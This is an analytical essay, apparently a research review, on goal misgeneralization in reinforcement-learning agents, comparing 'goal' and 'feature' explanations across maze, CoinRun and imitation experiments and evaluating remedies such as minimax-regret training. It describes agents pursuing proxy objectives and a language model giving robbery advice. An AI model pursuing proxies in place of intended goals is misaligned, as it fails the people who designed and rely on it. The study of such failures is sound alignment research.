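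"Habit" is a closer description. Psychologists usually call an action habitual if an animal keeps performing it after its outcome has lost its value, and the blue key is worthless when there are no locks. But in an everyday habit, each step sets off the next, and a network of this type has no memory of its last step. Something visible in the current picture, such as which keys are left in the maze, must set off the next approach.

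That makes it a stage detector, meaning it responds to signs of how far the level has progressed. The agent's behavior in the training levels and in most cross-maze runs fits a single rule: it approaches whichever remaining object comes first in the order blue key, green key, red key, gem. This rule was never wrong in training, and it also explains why the agent goes straight to the gem when there is nothing else to collect.

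The student also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a layer's activations. From the third layer listed in the results, a probe could identify the current target 99.3% of the time, and the student describes the middle of the network as identifying the goal before later layers work out the direction. In an ordinary level, though, the stage determines the current target, so high accuracy would be expected whether the network represented the target or the stage.

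This doesn't explain how the agent finds its way through the maze to the blue key. On that part of the route, knowing the target lets us predict a whole series of turns, as it did with the cheese. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a study of a small agent in an open-ended game, reports that its agent had "goal-conditioned reflexes" that could be at least partly redirected, but no redirectable reasoning over long stretches of time. For the Heist agent, too, "target" is a reasonable word for what it heads toward on each part of the route, but "stage detector" is the better name for what sets the order.

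Two experiments could overturn that. The first would place the gem next to the agent and the blue key at the far end of a long corridor. Training never gave the agent a choice of order, so a pure stage detector should ignore the distance and fetch the key, whereas an agent that weighed each object's value against its distance should start taking the gem once the corridor is long enough. The second would put the agent in a level with the blue lock already open but a blue key still in the maze. If the agent heads for the green key, its choice depends on the locks, but if it heads for the blue key, it is responding to the key itself, much as the keys-and-chests agent did with the keys it couldn't use.

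## Why do some agents follow colour and others shape?

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the reward always lay in one part of the level, so an agent could learn the place instead of the object. Langosco and colleagues removed that ambiguity in their yellow-line maze, where the game put the line in a random spot in every training level. The yellow gem and the red line in the test levels were also in random spots. Over 102 runs the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. (They left out runs where it had to cross the red line to get to the gem.)

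Position can't explain the agent's preference for the yellow gem, because an agent that headed for some corner would have reached the gem and the line about equally often. The training object was both yellow and a line, and in the test the agent had to choose between the two properties. Langosco and colleagues described the behavioural objective as "navigating to the yellow object". Pursuing that objective is a failure only if the designer wanted lines, since the training reward was equally consistent with wanting yellow things.

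### Lines the agent couldn't see

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) set out to reproduce this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, they noticed that the agent often couldn't see the objects. The game draws each level at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent, so in the largest mazes a square is two or three pixels wide and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, line objects were invisible to the agent about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. For this reason, they call the original result relatively weak.

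Invisible lines can't account for all of it, though. Suppose an agent took whichever object it could see, and chose at random when it could see both or neither. It would take the gem in about 65% of levels:

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5 - 0.2}{2} = 0.65$$

The observed 89% is well above that, even with only 102 runs. The agent did favour the gem, but in many of those runs it had no red line to reject.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the game to study the preference. They redrew the objects in pure colours, because the original gem and line were slightly different yellows and the red line had a few yellow pixels. They fixed the maze at 5×5 squares and removed the dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Training an agent then took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

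An agent's preference was measured by which object it reached first, and its capability by how many steps it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a randomly moving one about 96. Because an agent can step on an object by accident, another test paired a yellow line with an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so reaching one object first 80% of the time counts as a full preference.

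### How reading one colour can look like wanting yellow

A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. These are the colour channels, and they are separate from the channels inside the network that earlier sections described. Yellow has no grid of its own. A pure yellow pixel is 255 in red, 255 in green and 0 in blue, and the network's first layer multiplies the three values by learned weights and adds them up:

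$$h = w_R R + w_G G + w_B B$$

The table shows how strongly three very simple hypothetical agents respond to a pixel of each object on a black background, where every background pixel is 0. One agent reads only the red channel ($w_R = 1$), one reads only the green ($w_G = 1$), and one reads both equally ($w_R = w_G = 0.5$).

| Object | Red, green, blue | Reads red | Reads green | Reads both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
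| Yellow line (training) | 255, 255, 0 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Yellow gem | 255, 255, 0 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Red line | 255, 0, 0 | 255 | 0 | 127.5 |
| Green line | 0, 255, 0 | 0 | 255 | 127.5 |

All three respond identically to the yellow line, so training reward cannot distinguish between them. The same is true of any weights with $w_R + w_G = 1$.

If the green-reading agent is offered a yellow gem and a red line, it goes to the gem because it sees the red line as black, like the background. An observer would conclude that the agent wants yellow things more than lines, but the gem is the only object it can detect. If the same agent is offered a yellow gem and a green line, it sees both at full strength. The green line is identical to the training line in the green channel, while the gem has the wrong shape, so the agent will probably go to the line. The same observer would now conclude that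 it wants lines.

The red-reading agent does the reverse, choosing the red line but not the green one. Only the agent that reads both channels is likely to choose the gem in both tests, because the gem looks twice as bright to it as either line. This account is simplified, since real networks have many filters, each covering several pixels.

### One hundred seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line against the game's usual textured backgrounds, then ran each on the same 1,000 test levels. They changed only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The seed determined the network's initial weights and the levels the agent trained on.

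Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and several had no preference. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem. Most remained competent, but some lost much of their skill when the line was blue.

Langosco and colleagues reported that behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across seeds. The hundred agents did behave nearly alike in the red-line test, but the green-line test shows that they hadn't all learned the same thing.

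Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that preferred the green line had learned to detect the goal mainly through the green channel, and that those that stayed with the gem had used the red channel. The second claim is doubtful, because agents relying on the red channel should have preferred the red line to the gem, and the paper reports no such group in these tests. The results fit better if the agents that stayed with the gem used both channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference between the red and green tests to the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three channels.

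They checked this by training 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results of the red-line and green-line tests were much closer for these agents. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that chose the red line were somewhat less competent, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or the mouse that represents the agent.

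If the colour channel explains these choices, an agent's choice between the green and red lines should predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. It did, with an $R^2$ of 0.56, or a correlation of about 0.75. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a more robust relationship. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line, as an agent that followed only the green channel would. But it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem, which such an agent would not do. They think it may have learned both shape and colour, with shape counting for more.

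Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red channel shows the goal, and expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. An agent that read only the red channel should have gone to the yellow line, which is identical to the training line in that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain the split.

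The same agents also chose a red line over a blue or green one more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they were avoiding the other line rather than ignoring it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may perceive blue and green lines as walls. If so, a yellow line could look like a goal in the red channel and like a wall in the green one, and some agents would stay away from it. This is a guess, but it would mean that an agent's response to a colour depends on everything in the maze that had that colour, not just the goal.

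### Rare seeds

White is at full strength in all three channels, which gives an agent even more ways to detect it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. They then searched the results for oddities:

- Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 didn't prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow line, apparently because they ignored blue.
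- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and strongly favoured purple lines.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and did well in every test.

Each agent played 1,000 levels per pair, so random variation in testing can't explain a preference as strong as Agent-439's. The rarity of such agents is very uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000, and because the researchers were looking for unusual behaviour.

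Image classifiers' preference for shape over colour also varies with the random seed. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 copies of one network that differed only in their initial weights. They then tested whether each network matched an object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. The networks matched by shape 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, although their accuracy on ordinary images was almost identical. On a different set of test pictures the average was 95.8%, so the measured preference also depends on the pictures used.

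The training task also matters. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) reports that agents taught equal numbers of colour words and shape words came to favour colour. Brown and Young's maze agents tended to follow shape more than colour. They trained each agent with a single seed, though they trained many closely related agents.

Variation between runs is a wider problem in reinforcement learning. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that policies with similar scores can still behave differently, which makes safety checks unreliable. They measure how much runs disagree by comparing policies in the situations the policies visit. By that measure, two yellow-line agents could agree almost perfectly in training and still behave differently when they first encounter a green line.

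### Is "yellow things" the agent's goal?

The description "it wants yellow things" fits the results of the red-line test but not the green-line test, where many of the same agents passed up the yellow gem. "It wants lines" has the opposite problem. The channel explanation accounts for both results with one assumption about each agent. Unlike "it wants yellow things", it also gives a reason to expect that an agent's choice between green and red lines will predict its choice between the gem and the red line.

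A defender of the goal account can revise the goal to "things that are bright in the green channel". That would predict the agent's behaviour as well as the channel explanation does, but only because it restates that explanation as a goal. The revision also loses some of the goal account's appeal, which was that an observer could name the agent's goal without examining how it processes images.

It is reasonable to say, as the goal account does, that most of these agents were looking for an object. They went efficiently to one object or the other, even when the objects were new to them. Some took an average of 38 steps to find objects they couldn't see, compared with 96 for random movement, so they had learned a way of searching a maze that didn't depend on seeing the target. But it is a mistake to assume that they sort objects into the categories a person would use.

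The loose form of the feature account also does poorly. "It followed colour" predicts that the agents will choose the yellow gem over the green line, and is wrong about the same agents as "it wants yellow things". Ramanauskas and Şimşek arrived at the more precise version, that each agent relies on particular colour channels, after looking at the results. They couldn't use it to predict which channel a given seed would favour, and it led them to a wrong prediction about the agents trained on a red line. They also inferred the channels from the agents' choices. A more direct test would be to blank one colour channel in the image and see which agents get lost.

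Dorn, Alex and Krueger had the same difficulty in another simple environment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between goals was "often inexplicable". They propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. This explanation uses the terms of both accounts, goals and features.

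Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that their 5×5 maze may be too uniform for an agent to learn anything general about shape or colour, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference for one or the other. In the simple maze, however, researchers had to test each agent to find out what it had learned, because training with a new seed could produce a different result.

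## Do the other published cases need a goal to explain them?

Shah and colleagues reproduced the CoinRun failure and, in the same paper, presented four other systems as having learned the wrong goal: an agent that keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone, an agent that cuts down all the trees it depends on, an agent that follows a partner going the wrong way, and a language model that asks an unnecessary question. Each case can also be described in terms of learned features, and nobody seems to have tested the situations in which the two descriptions predict different behavior.

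### A definition that doesn't test for agency

Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. They count its behaviour as consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

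Langosco and colleagues ask for more. In their formal definition they compare two explanations of a run $\tau$, the record of what happened in an episode. The system may be an agent pursuing some reward function, or it may be a "device", a fixed rule for choosing actions that has no objective. They average the probability of the run over many possible reward functions to get $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and over many possible devices to get $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A policy misgeneralizes its goal only if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its runs there,

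$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't include that comparison. The behaviour has to fit a goal, but the goal doesn't have to fit it better than a list of learned responses would. This lets them apply the definition to any learning system, including a language model. But a case can then meet their definition without favouring the goal account over the feature account.

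### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues built a small grid world, fully visible to the agent, in which apples are worth 1 point and monsters chase the agent. The agent loses 1 point when a monster catches it. If the agent has a shield, it loses no points, and the contact destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields themselves are worth no points.

Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were a threat for most of that time, so shields were worth collecting. In 200-step test episodes, the agent again collected shields early on, which was sensible. But once all the monsters were gone, it didn't switch completely to apples and kept collecting many spare shields, which took time it could have spent on apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples once the monsters were gone.

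The researchers designed this example to produce the failure. When Maximilian Kaufmann asked on a forum how much adjustment the published examples had needed, Rohin Shah answered that the researchers had wanted exactly this mechanism from the beginning and had to change the setup quite a bit before the results were fairly clean. So the example shows that this kind of failure can happen, but it is poor evidence of how often it does.

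The best goal description is that the agent seeks to have shields as well as apples. The best feature description is that it moves towards both, with the strength of each pull learned in situations that usually included a monster. The agent with 100-step episodes fits the feature description well because it had practice in levels without monsters. A defender of the goal account can say that the longer episodes taught a different goal, but then episode length is most of the explanation.

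The two descriptions should differ when the agent already holds several shields and meets a monster. Contact takes away a shield but no points. An agent that wants to have shields should dodge the monster to keep them, just as hard with five shields as with one. An agent that is merely drawn to shields on the grid has no reason to protect the ones it holds, so any dodging should fade as the danger to its score falls. Shah and colleagues report how many shields the agent picks up, which doesn't show which description is right.

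### Felling the last tree

The tree-harvesting agent learns continually in a single grid world that never resets, and it earns reward for chopping trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to chop at a sustainable rate.

At first the agent is unskilled and trees are plentiful, so chopping faster brings more reward. As its skill improves, the agent itself makes trees scarce, without any outside change to the environment. It keeps chopping as fast as it can until none are left, and its reward collapses. The trees eventually grow back, and the agent recovers and learns to chop sustainably. Shah and colleagues point out that if extinction were permanent, the agent could never recover.

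They use the case to argue that goal misgeneralization doesn't depend on a separate test phase, because whenever a system acts, its latest situation is a test and everything before it was training. That seems right, but it's less clear whether the case meets their own definition, which requires quick tuning. The agent learned the intended task only after a collapse gave it new evidence. A reader of their forum post drew the opposite lesson, that the agent succeeded after making one mistake.

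The goal "chop trees as fast as possible" describes the agent's behavior well up to the collapse, but so does the response "go to the nearest tree and chop it". With trees everywhere, the two predict nearly the same behavior. Their predictions would differ if the agent stood between a lone tree three squares to the left and a dense grove four squares to the right. Going left first would delay its arrival at the grove by six steps. If the grove yields about a tree per step, the detour gains one tree and loses about six. An agent that maximizes its rate of chopping should therefore skip the lone tree, while an agent that responds to the nearest tree should take it. Nobody appears to have run this test, though it would be easy to do.

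The recovery also doesn't show whether a goal is needed to explain the agent's behavior. Once the trees ran out, the old policy earned less reward, and the learning algorithm changed the policy. One can call this a change of goal or a change in how the agent responds when few trees are left.

### Following a partner who is wrong

The agent that follows its partner is better evidence than the shield agent, since nobody designed it to fail. It comes from a separate DeepMind project on imitation, described in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in a particular order that it isn't told. The order is a loop, which the agent can follow in either direction. A random guess at the order is right one time in three with four spheres, and one time in twelve with five. The agent gets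 +1 for a correct sphere and −1 for a wrong one. After a mistake, the wrong sphere counts as the start of a new attempt.

In training, a scripted partner programmed with the correct order moved between the spheres, appearing and disappearing at random. It almost never made a mistake, so copying it reliably earned reward.

Shah and colleagues then swapped in an "anti-expert", a partner that visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it and, according to their video page, did far worse than a random policy. With five spheres, for example, a partner that always skips the next sphere in the loop makes every visit after the first a mistake, so an agent that followed it through twenty visits would score $1 - 19 = -18$. The agent would have done much better by avoiding the spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that agents trained without a partner learned to do that and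 scored zero.

Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, give the agent's goal as "follow the red agent", red being the partner's colour. This fits the videos, but it doesn't fit what the agent does when the partner disappears. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent gained from its partner as follows:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

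$E$ is the partner's own score. The three $A$ terms are the agent's scores when the partner stays for the whole episode, leaves halfway through, or never appears. An agent that follows perfectly but cannot score alone matches the partner in the first case, gets half the partner's score in the second and gets nothing in the third, so its CT is $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. An agent that also remembers the route after the partner leaves has a CT of 1.

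According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the same study, the best agent scored 0.85 in open worlds with four spheres and a recording of a human as its partner. The agent kept scoring well for several stretches of 900 steps after its partner had left. If the partner had shown it a wrong route before leaving, the agent kept repeating that route.

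An agent whose goal was to follow the partner would have had nothing to do at that point. Its goal is better described as visiting the spheres in the order its partner showed it. This description also fits a test with 1,000 trials in which the partner went round the loop in one of the two directions. Both directions gave the same reward, and the agent went in its partner's direction in every loop it completed.

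Described in terms of features, the agent moves towards its partner while it can detect one and otherwise retraces a route held in its memory, which the maze agents lacked. An extra training objective, predicting where the partner was, made the partner's position hard to ignore. Agents trained without that objective scored zero.

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest an experiment that would separate these descriptions, in which the spheres move at the moment the partner leaves but their order stays the same. An agent that had learned the order would go to the spheres in their new places, and an agent that had learned a route would go to where they used to be. The researchers list this among the limitations of their study and didn't run it.

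The researchers did test partners whose movements contained random noise, which the agent had never met in training. The agent could still work out and remember the route until the noise exceeded 30%, and it could follow its partner even at 50%, so it wasn't copying each movement exactly. But a slightly erratic partner still passes through the same places in the same order, so this result is compatible with the agent remembering either the route or the order.

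### Why didn't the penalties stop it?

The agent receives its reward as part of its input, so the network had evidence of its mistake at every wrong sphere. If the agent had been trying to score points, it should have stopped following its partner after a few such mistakes.

Such a network can learn from penalties, so an inability to do so isn't the explanation. When the researchers trained an agent only in small, simple worlds, it learned to follow the partner, then to remember the route, and finally to do without the partner. It tried spheres, worked out the correct order from the results, and eventually visited them more efficiently than the partner did. Its CT fell back towards zero while its score kept rising.

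The researchers were studying imitation, so they kept their main agent from reaching this last stage. The training program made the worlds harder when the agent's CT rose above an upper threshold and easier when it fell too low, so that the agent still needed its partner. It therefore had a lot of practice at learning from partners and almost none at recognizing when one was wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the failure "objective misgeneralisation" and say it is unsurprising, given that the agent had met only near-perfect experts. That reason fits the feature account equally well. Nobody has reported how the independent agent from the small worlds behaves with an anti-expert, though it would be a natural comparison.

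They also found a unit in the main agent's memory that they named the "goal neuron". It becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active while the agent remains there, whether or not the visit earned a positive reward. In this game "goal" is another word for a sphere, so the unit's activity indicates that the agent is inside one. This is no evidence that the network represents an outcome the agent is trying to reach. The unit's activation regardless of reward fits an agent that keeps visiting the wrong spheres.

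Of the four cases, this one most needs a goal to explain it. In a world with obstacles to jump over, an observer can predict where the agent will go after its partner has left better from the order of the spheres than from the agent's last few movements. But the observer has to learn that order from the partner, not from the reward. The order also changes from one episode to the next, so the agent kept from training a way of acquiring destinations rather than a particular order.

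### A language model that asks "What's 6?"

The last case, from 2022, involves DeepMind's large language model Gopher. Gopher learned the task through few-shot learning, in which a model sees some worked examples in its prompt and its weights don't change. Shah and colleagues gave it ten examples of a conversation about evaluating an expression such as $x + y - 3$. In each example, the expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model asked the user for their values before answering.

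At test time the expressions had zero, one or three unknowns. With one or three, Gopher asked the right questions. With zero, it always asked the user at least one question before answering, such as "What's 6?" There was no reward to lose, so the only harm was a pointless exchange.

The results for one and three unknowns rule out the crudest feature description, that the model had copied a two-question script. A better feature description is that the model asks about each unknown and always replies to an expression with a question first, as it did in all ten examples. The goal description would be that it tries to learn something from the user before it answers. A reader of Shah and colleagues' forum post preferred a feature description, attributing the failure to faulty pattern-matching and finding it awkward to say that language models have goals at all.

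A user could test the two explanations by supplying the values upfront, as in "$x + y - 3$, where $x$ is 2 and $y$ is 5". A model whose goal is to get information from the user already has it and should answer, while a model that has learned to reply with a question should still ask. There seems to be no published result for this test, nor any published repeat of the original test on newer models, so the original result shouldn't be taken as a description of language models in 2026. Outside researchers couldn't easily have checked that result on Gopher, which DeepMind never released to the public.

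Shah and colleagues found a different difficulty with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It would give detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. This could be goal misgeneralization, but OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so such answers might have scored well. InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters would have marked them high and others low. Shah and colleagues conclude that the classification depends on how the raters would have reacted to a polite refusal. If they would have preferred one, the model misgeneralized. Otherwise, it gave the raters what they had asked for, and the fault lay in the instructions. The model's answer is the same in both cases, so studying the model alone can't show which is correct.

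## Do the two accounts call for different remedies?

The InstructGPT case depended on what training had rewarded, and most remedies researchers have tried for goal misgeneralization change the training too. If agents fail because they learned the wrong goal, a remedy designed around goals should have some advantage over one that only breaks up correlations between features.

### A few misplaced coins

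Langosco and colleagues tried the simplest remedy by training a series of CoinRun agents, each with the coin randomly placed in a different share of levels. Misgeneralization fell a great deal when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and fell further as the share rose.

That is a large effect for such a small difference in reward. The blind script that Armstrong and colleagues used as a baseline missed a randomly placed coin in 44.5% of levels. An agent that missed coins at that rate in 2% of its training levels would lose $0.02 \times 0.445$, or about 0.9% of its reward.

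On the feature account, the rare levels should have much more than 2% of the influence on what the agent learns. PPO changes the weights more when a result is further from the critic's prediction, and running past a coin for no reward is much further from that prediction than winning an ordinary level. This is inferred from how PPO works, not measured.

In one version of their experiment, Shah and colleagues placed the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along every training level. Over ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes per agent, these agents also did well when the coin was anywhere in the level. The feature account can explain this, because in the agent's limited view a coin at the 80% mark looks the same as one at the 30% mark and so triggers the same response. But an agent that had learned to want coins would also do well, so the result doesn't favour either account.

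### Why the corner kept its pull

A little variety helped less in the mazes. When Langosco and colleagues widened the region around the top-right corner where the cheese could lie, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. For the $n=5$ network, the region was 20% of the width of the largest mazes, much like the coins of Shah and colleagues, yet the network still often passed up cheese elsewhere.

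Part of the difference may be that the maze agent sees the whole maze, so "top right of the picture" is a feature its network can respond to. The CoinRun agent has no comparable cue until the end wall appears.

However, the maze results don't fit the simplest version of the feature account, in which the network relies on whichever feature best predicts reward. Once the region is larger than one square, reaching the cheese still predicts the reward perfectly, but reaching the corner doesn't. With a 5×5 region, the cheese is outside the exact corner in most mazes. The network should therefore have relied on the cheese while the region was still small, but it didn't.

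It is better to ask which feature predicts the right *move*. Suppose the route to the cheese is 60 steps long, and the route to the corner splits from it four steps before the end. An agent heading for the corner then makes the right move on the first 56 steps. Training puts little pressure on the agent to stop heading for the corner over most of the maze, and the agent only needs to learn to respond to cheese near the end of the route. If an experimenter then moves the cheese to the far side of the maze, the agent still tends to head for the corner.

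This would explain why the region had to be large. Heading for the corner gives the wrong move early in the route only when the cheese often lies far from the corner. The explanation also fits the regression on the $n=5$ network, in which cheese attracted the agent less the further it was from the corner. Although the explanation came after the results, it is more specific than the goal account. Under that account, the agent's goal can be described as "the top-right area", but this doesn't explain why the goal would persist when the region is made somewhat larger.

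### Average reward and worst-case regret

Moving the coins works if someone already knows that their position is the problem. Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is that designers must anticipate every relevant kind of variety before they deploy a system. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose automating part of this work with a program that looks for levels where the agent does much worse than it could.

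Ordinary training aims for what they call maximum expected value, the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels $\Lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[V^R(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

where $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$. The regret of a policy in a level is how far it falls short of the best possible policy there:

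$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Training for minimax expected regret means finding the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the mix of levels to make that regret as large as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[G^R(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

The two objectives treat rare levels very differently. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy leads to different behaviour than pursuing the intended objective, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner. Suppose one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing and reaching the cheese earns 1 point. The table compares three imaginary agents, ignoring discounting and cheese found by luck.

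| Agent | Average reward in training | Regret in the worst level |
|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.999 | 1 |
| Goes for the cheese, but fails 1% of the time in every level | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The corner agent has a better average than the clumsy cheese agent, although it is useless once the cheese moves. But the cheese agent has lower worst-case regret. If only one level in a million distinguished the two goals, the corner agent's average would be even closer to 1, while its worst-case regret would still be 1.

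Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each training objective, for rewards scaled between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which training may fall short of its objective. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some policy that counts as good enough on average pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, at the expense of the intended goal. This theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible. Training can do better than the worst case, as it did for the CoinRun agents trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels.

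The second theorem is a guarantee. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on every mix of levels $\Lambda'$ in the space from which the adversary chooses:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda') \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda') - \varepsilon$$

A policy that acted optimally in every level would have no regret, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any levels the adversary could pick, including the deployment levels.

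The argument assumes that the agent can see the whole level, as the maze agents can. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that sees only part of the level, like the one in CoinRun, because a single policy may not be able to act optimally in every level. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. In the yellow-line maze, the designer would first have to decide whether a red line or a yellow gem earns the reward.

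### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and touching the dish ended the episode. The third usually had three keys and ten chests, but its distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. The group trained agents with the share of distinguishing levels set at zero, at values from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and at 100 percent.

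In the corner and keys games, agents given ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough for them to generalize correctly. The regret-based methods stored 4,096 levels where the agent seemed to fall furthest short, and trained on those. ACCEL, the more advanced method, also edited copies of stored levels, for instance by adding or removing walls. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods generalized correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, while those given ordinary training did not.

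The strongest combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible score in each level. It generalized well in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000. The settings for the cheese games imply about 6,100 rounds of 256 newly generated levels, so at that share a whole training run would include only about 16 distinguishing levels, not counting copies.

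Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish game, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The adversary has to select levels for regret, not just for low scores. When it selected the levels where the agent scored worst, many were mazes where walls completely cut off the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with 18% of the ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The agents learned little in any kind of level.

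The regret-based methods also failed in some cases. When no training level placed the cheese outside the corner and edits could not move it, the adversary could not find a level that distinguished going to the cheese from going to the corner. Letting edits move the cheese solved this, but it required a designer to anticipate that the cheese might be elsewhere.

In the keys game, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best possible score in a level from the highest score the agent had ever achieved there. An agent rarely scores well by chance in a level with ten keys and only three chests, so the estimated gap between the best possible score and the agent's score stayed small. ACCEL therefore passed over the levels from which the agent would have learned most.

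The group also tested agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents had blind spots, where they failed to get the cheese although they found it elsewhere. A caption in the paper describes the adversary moving the cheese until the agent "internalizes the correct goal". The blind spots look more like the result of a response that training strengthened unevenly across the maze, although an agent could also fail at a particular square because the route there is hard.

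### Two guesses about the reward

Armstrong and colleagues wanted to fix the CoinRun agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first learned from ordinary levels which situations led to reward. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly going right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these with the training images and produced two guesses about the reward, one that gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end and one that gave a high score for getting the coin.

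A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two guesses and got the coin in 65.42% of 50,000 test levels. For a second agent, a person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each guess and pick the one that showed success. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the chosen guess and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The standard agent got it in 59.13%.

Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement, because the final agent beat the blind script by 16.20 percentage points and the standard agent beat it by only 3.63. The improvement is smaller when measured by missed coins. The standard agent missed 40.87% of coins and the final agent missed 28.30%, a reduction of less than a third. The researchers also say that ACE uses no new reward information, which is true of the game's own reward. But the person's choice provides information about which objective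 the designers intended, which the training levels did not determine.

Armstrong and one of his co-authors worked at Aligned AI Limited and had a commercial interest in ACE, which the paper describes as proprietary. The paper's description of the algorithm is too brief for outsiders to reproduce the result. Giving another agent the same 100,000 extra steps with the "reach the end" guess would have helped show how much of the gain came from the choice of reward and how much from practice in the new levels.

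### Did thinking in goals help?

The success of these remedies did not depend on whether their designers thought of the agent as having a goal. Varying the coin's position breaks a correlation, and supporters of either account would recommend it.

The regret method looks like a better candidate because Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy as a reward function. In the corner game, the proxy gives a point the first time the mouse reaches the corner. But the definition is awkward in the keys game, where the proxy rewards each key and each chest in proportions they don't specify. They measured pursuit of the proxy there by counting the keys the agent was carrying.

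The proof of their guarantee doesn't use the proxy, and the adversary compares only the agent's score with the best score available. An agent that went to the corner and one that got stuck behind a wall would both have high regret, so the method would treat them the same way. Researchers had already developed this kind of training to make agents learn faster and cope with difficult levels. The method therefore doesn't depend on the distinction between a wrong goal and a missing skill, which the term "goal misgeneralization" is meant to mark.

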